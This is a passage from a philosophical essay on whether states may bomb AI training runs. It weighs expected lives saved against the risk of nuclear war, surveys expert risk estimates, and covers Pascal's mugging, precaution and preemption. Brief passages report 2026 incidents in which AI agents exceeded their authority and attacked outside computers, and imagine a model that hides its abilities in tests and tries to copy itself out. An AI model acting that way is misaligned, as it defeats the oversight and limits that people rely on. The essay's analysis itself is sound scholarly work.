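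The Gulf strikes are more informative about r. According to the same Reuters report, the Emirates are revising the plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings. A first strike on a training run might prompt similar precautions, which would make a second strike harder. The Gulf strikes offer very little guidance on q. The Gulf states that Iran hit have no nuclear weapons, a war was already under way, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which said it was trying to identify how the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work, wasn't trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

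### Escalation as a cost

China and the United States lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think a missile strike on a data centre would probably be even more dangerous, and that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

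Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that a government might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it feared that the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They think this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. But both sides would be frightened at such a moment, and the paper warns that even unjustified fear of losing a nuclear deterrent to AI could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A strike is therefore most likely when q is unusually high.

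An attacker can't easily raise r without also raising q. Suppose hitting fifty sites instead of one increases the chance of ending the project for good from one in five to four in five. Then r rises to 0.8 per cent and the attack saves about 66 million lives on average. But if bombing fifty sites in a nuclear-armed country moves the attacker from the second case to the third, the attack also kills 250 million people on average. The larger strike therefore fails the test that the smaller one passed, even though it is four times as likely to end the project.

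Quiet sabotage may do better by this measure. A cyberattack that lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 0.02 per cent, but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of the smaller war, is still expected to save more lives than it takes.

Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, doubts that anyone can put useful numbers on the likely results of using force. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) argues against letting AI systems advise governments on when to fight, but his reasons apply equally to estimates made by people. He discusses the just-war condition of a reasonable prospect of success and a second principle, which discourages limited force, such as a single missile strike, when it is likely to grow into open war.

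On the first principle, Renic argues that leaders have routinely overestimated their chances of winning and underestimated the losses, and that outside experts wrongly expected Ukraine to collapse within days in 2022. Wars also depend partly on will and luck, which nobody can measure. The meaning of success is unclear too. NATO was always going to win militarily in Libya in 2011, but the country then collapsed. Renic thinks success should mean a just peace. By that standard, toppling Gaddafi was not enough, and destroying a data centre would not be either. The attack would have to reduce the danger from AI and lead to a settlement that keeps it low.

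On the second principle, Renic draws on Daniel Brunstetter, who argues for a presumption against escalation. This presumption is stricter than adding qM to the strike's expected harm, because the attacker must show that the risk of war is low, not just give a best guess.

The calculation is still needed despite Renic's scepticism, because a government that decides to strike is betting that the risk of war is small enough, whether or not it writes down a figure. But he gives a good reason to distrust a strike that only narrowly passes. In the second case of the worked example, the strike passes when q is 1 per cent and fails when it is 2 per cent, and an intelligence agency is very unlikely to be able to tell those two apart.

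The calculation also needs a limit on which benefits it credits to the strike. A nuclear war that killed five billion people might well end AI development too. In the third case, that adds a 5 per cent chance of removing a 10 per cent risk to 3.2 billion survivors. This would save an expected 16 million lives, about as many as the strike saves by destroying the data centre. The third case still fails with this added, but few defenders of a strike would want to count a nuclear war's effect on AI risk in its favour.

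### Lost cures and future people

The calculation so far leaves out the training run's possible benefits. A superintelligence that turned out well might cure diseases that kill millions every year. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the strike delays by one year medicines that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. That adds six million deaths to the strike's toll, so in the second case it would lead to 16 million deaths and prevent 16.4 million. If the delay were two years, the strike would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

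The defender can reply that another developer would deliver the same medicines almost as soon. That may be true, but that developer would probably also bring much of the same danger, so r would be small. It is inconsistent to claim that a strike delays the danger by years but the cures by only a few weeks, unless there is some reason to expect the cures from safer systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the fear of losing control of AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, yet he now gives the lost benefits very heavy weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without a radical advance in medicine, so on his models it is often worth accepting even a high probability of catastrophe. In a critical reply, the Swedish mathematician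 Olle Häggström (2026) calls the paper's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The surgery comparison leaves out consent, since a patient agrees to the operation but the billions of people a training run might endanger haven't agreed to the run. The lost cures still count against the strike, though, because the people who would go without them didn't agree to losing them either.

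Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside the wider aim of reducing extinction risk, and he says a complete answer would have to include factors he omits. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a loss on top of the deaths, but anyone who thinks it is will use a much larger N. If N includes a thousand future people for every person alive today, the break-even r in the third case falls from 3 per cent to about 0.003 per cent, and the worked example passes easily.

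That result depends on nuclear war leaving the future intact. Suppose one such war in ten would end humanity or cripple it permanently. A 5 per cent risk of war is then a 0.5 per cent risk of losing the same future, while the strike removes only a 0.2 per cent risk. The strike fails however large the future population is, because that number multiplies both sides. If only one such war in a hundred had that effect, the strike would pass. So counting a very large future population doesn't automatically favour bombing. It mostly means comparing two risks of extinction instead of two numbers of deaths.

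### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Tomlin (2019), in *Subjective proportionality*, points out that no real defender knows what the threat is and what each response would do, although philosophers who write about proportionality often assume this knowledge. It therefore matters whether one judges a strike by the facts, by the evidence or by what the attacker believes. Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, calls these the fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative standpoints and uses them to ask who is liable to defensive harm, but they are just as useful for judging a strike.

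If a strike is judged by the facts, whether it was proportionate depends on what the model would have done. If the model would have been harmless, the strike prevented no catastrophe and the deaths were for nothing. If the model would have killed everyone and the strike prevented this, the strike was proportionate, even if a general ordered it on a hunch. A government can't apply this standard in advance, and it may not be able to apply it afterwards either, because a successful strike destroys the system that would have provided the evidence.

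If r depends on the attacker's beliefs, a president who is certain that a rival's run will end the world, and that bombing will prevent it, can treat r as close to 1. Almost any bombing then passes the expected-harm test, no matter how he became certain. His sincerity might affect how harshly we should blame him, but the people he bombs have no reason to accept it as the standard.

The sum makes most sense when r and q are the probabilities that the available evidence supports. A government that acted carefully might meet this standard even if it turned out to be wrong, but one that ignored reassuring intelligence would not. However, the two sides have different evidence. The developers have their safety tests, while a foreign government may have satellite photographs and perhaps a spy. A strike could therefore be proportionate on the attacker's evidence even when the developers have good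 reason to think the run is safe. This is a strong argument for inspections. A government that had refused an offer to see the tests would have a weak excuse for not knowing what they showed.

Even with the best evidence, comparing expected harms may be too simple. Tomlin calls it the natural way to handle uncertainty but argues that it is flawed. To see why someone might agree, suppose a police marksman sees a man about to open a flask in a stadium of 50,000 people. There is one chance in 10,000 that the flask holds a gas that would kill them all; otherwise it holds coffee. Shooting him saves five lives on average and kills one person. Many people would still think it wrong to kill a man who is almost certainly holding coffee, but far fewer would object if the odds of gas were one in ten.

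The bare sum also leaves out the margin that a lesser-evil justification needs. In McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense*, the harm to an innocent bystander must be substantially less than the harm prevented, and nearly everyone who died in a nuclear war would be such a bystander. If saving two people is enough to justify killing one, the break-even r in the second case doubles to about 0.24 per cent, and the worked example fails. If the ratio must be ten to one, the break-even r is 1.2 per cent. But with no risk of war, the break-even r would be only about 1 in 40,000 even at a ratio of a thousand to one.

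## Whether speculative harms can justify force

The worked example used an invented 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A government would need a real figure, and would be using it as a reason to kill people. Nobody has seen a superintelligence get out of control, so every available figure is a judgment, and careful people's judgments differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Where the estimates come from

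*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, cites the survey's finding that 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

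The answers depended on the wording. Grace's team asked randomly chosen groups slightly different questions. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way, and its median was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and its median was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. A government could double its estimate of the risk by quoting the second question instead of the first.

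The researchers' predicted dates were just as unstable. Rendall and colleagues cite the survey's estimate of a 50% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. When Grace's team asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, exchanged arguments for months. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

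The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. Neither side changed its views much. Even one of the best questions they found, which would be settled by 2030, was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

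| Who gave the estimate | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts | 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried experts | Study published 2024 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | Study published 2024 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |

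The superforecasters earned their record on questions that were settled within months or a few years, so it is a limited reason to side with them here. When the institute later scored the tournament's short-term questions, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to distrust their estimates of how soon AI will advance, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would be dangerous.

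Some people close to the technology give higher figures. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, as saying in 2023 that the probability of a catastrophic outcome was 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 per cent for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Amodei has an obvious commercial motive to reassure people, which makes his figure more striking, although telling investors that a product could end civilisation also tells them that it is powerful. Neither figure comes from a calculation that others could check.

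The behaviour of existing systems provides some direct evidence. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents exceeded their authority and in some cases attacked outside computers. These incidents show that developers can't reliably keep today's systems within limits, but they don't show that a superintelligence would pursue goals of its own or that nobody could stop it.

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that an intelligence recursion could set off. According to some tentative extrapolations in the paper, by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. If that is right, a dangerous system could arrive sooner than most of the survey respondents expected, and developers would have less time to notice that something had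 gone wrong. But the probability of loss of control also depends on what AI systems will be inclined to do, which can't be inferred from a trend in their research ability.

### How good the evidence has to be

Suppose the police know that one of twenty identical lorries contains a bomb, so each has a 5 per cent chance of containing it. In another city, an officer has a bad feeling about a lorry and, when her chief presses her for a number, says 5 per cent. An expected-harm calculation gives the same result in both cases, yet it seems clearly worse to shoot the driver in the second case.

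One reason is that a different officer might have said 50 per cent or one in a thousand, and the driver's life shouldn't depend on who was on duty. Another is that a few minutes of checking would probably change the second number a great deal. Neither reason shows that the second lorry is safe.

Estimates of catastrophe from AI are much more like the officer's. In the worked example, the strike removed a fiftieth of the total risk on average. If the total risk is 20 per cent, as the worried experts thought, the strike lowers it by 0.4 percentage points, easily enough to outweigh a 1 per cent risk of a war that kills a billion people. If the total is the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, the reduction is about 0.0024 percentage points, roughly fifty times too small. At the AI researchers' median of 5 per cent, the strike narrowly fails. The decision to bomb would therefore depend on which experts the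 president consulted.

A shaky estimate may still deserve some weight. Rendall and colleagues, following Olle Häggström, point out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Dismissing the danger as speculative in effect assigns it a probability of zero, and nobody has good evidence for that figure either.

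A shaky estimate of catastrophe may justify regulation without justifying force. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that in the nuclear industry and other fields we take stringent measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument for regulating AI at least as strictly as nuclear power. But nuclear regulators base their estimates on decades of data about how pumps and valves fail. And when a foreign reactor looks unsafe, its neighbours usually complain, offer technical help and demand inspections rather than bomb it.

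The developers can't prove that their run is safe. If a regulator stops it for that reason, the company has a weak complaint, because it loses only money. But an electrician on the night shift has a very strong complaint if a missile hits the building. Uncertainty about safety can therefore be a good reason to halt a run without being a good reason to kill the people who work there.

An attacker would also need evidence about the particular run. The surveys concern AI as a whole and give no figure for any one model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computation, but they admit that nobody knows what scale would produce dangerous capabilities. They chose a low limit for that reason, and models trained with several times as much computation are already in public use. Crossing such a limit could reasonably justify an inspection, but it is almost no evidence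 that a given run is likely to cause a catastrophe.

One can imagine better evidence. Inspectors might find that the model being trained had hidden its abilities in tests and tried to copy itself outside the facility, and independent teams might reproduce the result. The evidence would be stronger still if the people predicting disaster had used the same theory to correctly predict how several smaller models would behave. Their estimate would still be uncertain, but it would be based on more than intuition.

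### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The probabilities considered so far have been fairly large. But multiplying probability by harm can also justify force when the probability is very small, if the harm is large enough. Some philosophers think this shows that something is wrong with the method.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks his victim, Pascal, for ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, and claims he will use magic to repay him tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that this is true. The mugger therefore promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. On average, Pascal would receive 100 days in return for one, so he gives up his wallet.

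Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* and admitted at the end that he had no satisfactory solution. His later call for airstrikes is consistent with that admission because he thinks the catastrophe is very likely.

When the mugger in Bostrom's story raises his offer from ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet to two thousand times, Pascal sensibly replies that he finds the larger promise much harder to believe. He later loses his money because he names a probability and sticks to it while the promise grows. Governments could make the same mistake about AI. Unlike the number of people alive today, the number who might live in future is unknown, so an official with weak evidence can always compensate by assuming a much larger future population.

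Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that we should accept the strange conclusion. However small the chance of winning a gamble, he thinks the gamble is better than any given certain benefit if the prize is large enough. A 99 per cent chance of saving ten people seems better than certainly saving one, and a 98 per cent chance of saving a hundred seems better still. If each small fall in probability is worth accepting for a tenfold gain, then after about 1,400 steps the probability is below one in a million, and the last gamble must be better than the first. To avoid this, we'd have to say either that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the number of people saved, or that one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

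Those are serious problems, and Wilkinson raises others. On some theories that reject fanaticism, for instance, the right choice today can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, even though nobody can now affect that.

Even so, Wilkinson's argument gives little help to a government that wants to bomb a data centre. If each gamble would save ten times as many people as the last, the tenth would have to save more people than are now alive. The probability of success at that step is still about 90 per cent, and everything beyond it relies on imagined future populations. Wilkinson also compares only how good the gambles are. Someone could agree that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people is better than certainly saving one, and still deny that anyone may kill for that chance.

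Bradley Monton would treat a sufficiently small probability as zero, whatever the stakes. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that people who always follow expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death. Pascal, for example, might give money to one mugger after another if each promised him a large enough reward, however unlikely.

Deciding which probabilities are small enough to ignore is difficult. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, since that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day, and such men didn't worry about it. Monton thinks the threshold is up to the individual and puts his own at about one in two quadrillion. A strike with no risk of war had to lower the chance of catastrophe by only one in 40 million, which Buffon would ignore and Monton would count.

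Any threshold that protects people from Pascal's mugging can also let them ignore small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose each of 10,000 training runs carries a 1-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe. Buffon's rule lets each developer treat its own run as perfectly safe, although together the runs have about a 39 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Häggström's madman in Germany

In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström showed what this reasoning could mean for the use of force. He imagines the head of the CIA telling the American president that somewhere in Germany a madman is building a weapon to wipe out humanity. The madman has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and the agency doesn't know who or where he is. Häggström says a president who took Bostrom's arithmetic about extinction seriously might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Häggström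 cares a great deal about extinction, but he offered the example because he worried that politicians might take such arithmetic literally.

Whether the attack saves more lives than it takes depends on whose lives are counted. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive today saves 8,200 lives on average, while the attack would kill about 83 million, roughly ten thousand times as many. The attack passes this test only if future people count too. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who in one calculation assume "only" 100 trillion lives to come. On that figure, the attack saves 100 million lives on average, more than it would kill, and the president should order it.

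Émile Torres, who wrote the Current Affairs article, is a philosopher and a fierce critic of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres uses the Germany example to argue that longtermists would have to accept mass murder. Torres also warns in the article that people who believe the stakes are high enough may use "extraordinary means" against anyone in their way, and told Farsight, a magazine about the future, that true believers could use longtermism to justify violence.

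In *Response to Torres' “The Case Against Longtermism”*, Haydn Belfield replies that this is an old objection to every theory that judges acts by their results, and that other moral views are committed to the same act. He also points out that longtermists give high priority to peace and disarmament, and that longtermism doesn't have to rest on utilitarianism.

Belfield's reply is strongest if destroying Germany would certainly save humanity, which is how he states Torres's objection. Many people who believe in strict rights would allow that, though with horror. Häggström's president, however, would be killing 83 million people for a one-in-a-million chance of achieving anything. Few moral views other than a strict expected-value theory would permit the attack at those odds.

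Belfield also mentions disputing the hypothetical, and there are good grounds for doing so. A full-scale nuclear attack on a country in the middle of Europe would surely raise the risk of human extinction by far more than one in a million, so even a president who counted every future person should refuse. Still, it would be a little disturbing if the only thing wrong with killing 83 million people were that it might kill others later.

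A strike on a training run is much less extreme, because the attacker knows where the building is and nobody proposes to destroy the surrounding country. But a government that bombs a nuclear-armed rival's data centre, like Häggström's president, endangers millions of people who have nothing to do with the threat, and relies on a numerical estimate that those people have no way to challenge.

### Whether a 10 per cent risk escapes the problem

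Most people who worry about AI deny that they are relying on tiny probabilities. Belfield notes that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and thinks that good policies could reduce the risk by 1 to 10 per cent. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting. One person's vote is also very unlikely to be decisive, yet people don't consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

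This is a good reply to people who dismiss the whole subject. A 10 per cent chance of death is the risk of playing Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver, and nobody would call it fanatical to take the gun away.

The 10 per cent covers the whole danger, though, and a strike removes only part of it. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how easily an argument from a real danger can become a Pascal's mugging again. In his version, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger doesn't need to claim magical powers, because he can appeal to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

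In the worked example, the strike lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 500, which no one would call Pascalian. That figure assumed a one-in-five chance of ending the run's danger for good. If the owner would certainly rebuild within a year, the strike only gives safety research more time. If that extra year has a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, the strike lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That is far too little to outweigh a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war unless the attacker also counts future generations, and a defender who counts them has replaced the 10 per cent argument with Pascal's.

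When the probabilities are this small, it's also hard to know whether the strike helps or hurts. Pascal could have told the mugger that another stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. Similarly, a 1-in-100,000 chance that the bombing allows time for a breakthrough may be no greater than the chance that it puts a more careless developer in the lead. An attacker can reasonably claim to know which way a large effect will go, but probably can't claim this for such a tiny one.

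More simply, the comparison with voting fails because a vote that makes no difference wastes only an hour of the voter's time, whereas an attack that makes no difference still kills the people in the building and perhaps starts a war. We let people act on a very small chance of doing good when the loss is small and they bear it themselves.

### Precaution and its own catastrophes

Defenders of a strike may answer that it is a mistake to look for a probability, because waiting for good numbers is reckless when a danger is grave and the science is unsettled. This reasoning underlies the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. The rules vary greatly in strength.

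The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This principle is hard to reject, and it answers the objection that nobody has proved that superintelligence is dangerous. But it recommends no particular measure, and the two sides dispute whether an airstrike is cost-effective.

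Strong versions of the precautionary principle also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and environmentalists, says that people should take precautions against a threatened harm even if the causes are not fully established, and that the activity's proponent must bear the burden of proof. Scher and colleagues describe a similar demand about AI, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The signed statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

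Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself, because precautions carry risks too. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until they are sure it's safe, patients may die without it. If they ban nuclear power, people may burn more coal. In each case the principle forbids both the risky activity and the ban. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice one danger and neglect the others. He also thinks that when an outcome is frightening enough, people stop asking how likely it is.

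The objection is especially strong against a strike on a nuclear-armed state. The strong principle requires stopping the training run because the developer can't prove that it won't lead to a catastrophe, but it also rules out bombing, because the attacker can't prove that the bombing won't lead to a nuclear war. A defender who demands proof of safety from the developer but accepts a best guess from the attacker is applying the principle selectively.

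A third version of the precautionary principle applies only to catastrophes. Sunstein himself accepts a principle like this, provided that officials also consider the costs and dangers of the precaution. Stephen Gardiner develops a more exact form in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using maximin, a rule that the philosopher John Rawls discussed. Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks this is reasonable only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about doing better than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes threats such as those of a mugger who claims to have magical powers.

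If each option is judged by its worst outcome, bombing a data centre is no better than doing nothing, even though this rule at first seems suited to AI, where the probabilities are unreliable and extinction is as bad as outcomes get. The worst outcome of bombing one data centre is a nuclear war followed, some years later, by extinction caused by a superintelligence built somewhere else.

Defenders have a stronger argument if the strike enforces a worldwide ban that would otherwise hold. They could then say that the worst realistic outcome of striking is a nuclear war with survivors, while the worst outcome of not striking is extinction, so maximin would favour the strike. But the case would then fail Gardiner's condition that people care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum. If the cautious option guarantees only a world that has been through a nuclear war, nearly everyone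 cares enormously about doing better than that. Gardiner's principle fits cases in which caution requires a bearable sacrifice, such as doing without a profitable chemical, and not a strike that risks nuclear war.

Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener had already applied this kind of criticism to war. In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), they observe that American security strategy after the attacks of September 2001 was a military form of the strong precautionary principle. It called for attacks on potential enemies whose capabilities and intentions were uncertain, and it put the burden on suspect states to prove that they had no weapons of mass destruction. The "one percent doctrine" associated with Vice-President Dick Cheney dates from the same period.

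Stern and Wiener argue that a precaution can create new dangers, and that officials should assess all the risks a measure would increase along with the one it is meant to reduce. A war to disarm a state, for example, might kill civilians, draw troops away from a more urgent threat, and help terrorists recruit. Stern and Wiener don't conclude that governments should wait for certainty. The invaders of Iraq in 2003 found no stockpiles of the weapons they had gone in to remove, but the war still did harm. This doesn't prove that every preventive attack is a mistake, but it shows that a precautionary argument does little to protect a government from being wrong about the threat.

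Daniel Steel thinks the precautionary principle can survive Sunstein's objection if people apply it evenly. His *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) requires precautions to be consistent: the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Among precautions that pass this test, he favors those with smaller drawbacks. If a plausible route to disaster is enough evidence to act against a training run, it must also be enough to act against a strike. The route from bombing a nuclear power to nuclear war is, if anything, better understood than the route from a training run to extinction, because the weapons already exist and governments have detailed plans to use them.

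An airstrike on a nuclear-armed state fails Steel's test, while inspections, limits on chip sales and a negotiated halt have a good chance of passing. Covert sabotage is harder to judge, because whether it could plausibly start a war depends on what the victim discovers and how frightened its leaders already are. A strike on a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally might also pass, but the attacker would then have to show that the evidence about that particular run was strong enough to justify killing people.

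## Preemption, prevention and the last chance to act

The usual moral rule on striking first forbids force until an attack is about to happen, which gives a government the time it needs to gather good evidence about a training run. The third premise of the anticipated-harm argument sets this rule aside for harms as grave as extinction, because waiting could mean acting too late.

### Walzer's conditions

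Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, gives the best-known account of when a state may strike first. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, imagines a spectrum. At one end, a state throws up its arms against a blow that is already coming. At the other, it goes to war over a distant danger that it merely foresees. He draws the line earlier than most international lawyers do, at what he calls a sufficient threat:

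- the other side has shown a manifest intent to injure;
- it is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger;
- waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly magnify the risk.

Walzer's model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. In the previous three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser had also announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably didn't mean to attack first. But Egypt could keep its regular troops on the border indefinitely, while Israel could match them only by calling up reservists, who couldn't stay mobilized for long. Walzer defends Israel's first strike, so his conditions can be met even when the enemy might never have attacked.

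A training run still fails the first of them. The developers want a product, and their government may want power, but neither intends to create a system that nobody controls, since it would endanger them too. The agent that would do the harm doesn't exist yet. If it did, and testers had caught it planning to escape, one might say it had shown an intent to injure. That would be a reason to destroy the model, but it wouldn't show that the people guarding the building were hostile.

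Defenders of a strike might reply that intent is the wrong thing to look for. Walzer says that a person can be threatened only by someone who is threatening him, but he sets aside natural disasters, and a runaway AI is in some ways more like a flood than like Nasser's army. Intent matters to Walzer partly as evidence of danger, because troops near a border may only be on exercise. For AI, laboratory tests could perhaps provide that evidence. But intent also helps explain why Israel could kill Egyptian soldiers who hadn't yet fired, since they were the instruments of a hostile plan. A flood involves no such plan, so the comparison gives no similar reason to kill engineers.

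It's easier to argue that a run counts as active preparation, because the chips are already working. However, Walzer says that even the military build-up in an ordinary arms race is no threat unless it breaks a limit that states have agreed on, formally or tacitly. If building missiles isn't a threat without such a limit, training a model can't be one while no treaty restricts it.

A treaty would make a considerable difference. When Egypt closed the Straits, it broke an arrangement that most of the world had recognised since the Suez war of 1956, and Israel had repeatedly said it would treat a closure as a cause for war. A state that signed a ban on large training runs and then secretly broke it would be in a similar position. It might intend no harm, but it couldn't deny the other parties' right to be alarmed. This argument doesn't apply to a country that never accepted the ban, though Yudkowsky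 would be willing to bomb that country too.

Defenders rely most heavily on the danger of waiting. Rendall and colleagues write that the only chance to stop a system determined to thwart us would be before it reached superintelligence. If they are right, waiting would be extremely dangerous. But Walzer also requires the other two conditions, and some philosophers think requiring all three is too strict.

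### When the last chance comes before the evidence

Suppose a kidnapper locks a man in a mountain cabin and promises to kill him when the snow melts in three months. Tonight the kidnapper is asleep, and the prisoner will never have another chance to overpower him. Hardly anyone would tell the prisoner to wait, even though the killing is not imminent.

Examples like this suggest that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. Someone who faces a distant danger can usually call the police, run away or negotiate, so force isn't yet necessary. But when waiting would remove the only option, requiring imminence gives the wrong result. On this view, it's better to ask whether this is the last moment at which force would work.

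Huntsman defends a version of this idea for military commanders. He measures imminence by when the commander must decide, not by when the enemy will attack. The decision is imminent when she can no longer put off choosing between striking first and preparing to cope with the attack. But he also requires an aggressor, so a deadline alone doesn't justify striking first.

The Oxford philosopher David Rodin, whom Gildea interviewed in *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?* (2026), imagines an attacker who pulls the lever of a machine that takes a year to kill its victim. Rodin thinks the victim may use force at the start of that year if that is his only chance to interrupt the machine. But he doesn't think that knowing about a future attack is always enough, because someone must first have taken a wrongful step that sets the harm in motion. In another of his examples, a man has had an affair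 with the wife of a violent and jealous husband, who is leafing through some papers and is about to find a letter that will send him into a murderous rage. Rodin says the lover may not kill the husband, even if he is almost certain of this, because the husband has done nothing yet.

A training run is like Rodin's machine if catastrophe could follow without any further human decision, for example because the model escapes during training. It's more like the husband's search if the developers would still have to misread their tests and connect the finished model to the outside world. In 2026, models attacked outside computers during tests, which suggests that fewer human decisions may remain before a catastrophe than developers assume. Even so, a training run differs from Rodin's machine in that the machine was built to kill, and whoever pulls its lever presumably knows what it will do.

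The prisoner in the cabin also has excellent evidence, because the kidnapper has announced his plan. Suppose instead that an intelligence agency puts the chance that a foreign training run will cause a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. In three months, it expects a report that will either clear the run or, much less likely, raise the estimate to 1 in 10. If bombers could still stop the run in six months, the government should wait for the report. If they could stop it only this month, the government must decide without the report, but the deadline does not raise the chance of catastrophe above 1 in 1,000.

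The last safe moment to act seems to come before the end of every large training run, because any of them might produce a superintelligence that nobody could stop afterwards. The open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers have since trained many such models without causing a catastrophe. Defenders of force can fairly reply that this is what we would expect until the fatal run. But if harmless runs and the fatal one all look like a last chance, a government can't use that description to choose which to bomb. If it bombed twenty sites in nuclear-armed countries, and each strike carried a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the total risk would be about 18 per cent.

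The defenders therefore need a warning sign that harmless runs rarely show and that appears while a strike would still work. Hendrycks and Khoja's trigger, AIs designing their successors without human involvement, might be one. But a foreign government would need very good spies to know this had happened. Rendall and colleagues also report that experts disagree about whether even the developers would notice a system with the wrong aims before it took control.

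Allowing force only at the last chance to act would also rule out many early strikes. A large data centre takes a long time to build and bombers can reach it in hours, so a government that bombs the foundations can't normally claim that it had no later chance. It would need a special reason, such as the other side's plan to move the chips underground.

Slower methods have to start earlier. An inspection agreement might take years to negotiate, so the deadline for opening talks comes long before the deadline for launching a missile. A government that misses the chance to negotiate may later be right that only bombing is left, but it will share the blame for that.

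### Supreme emergency

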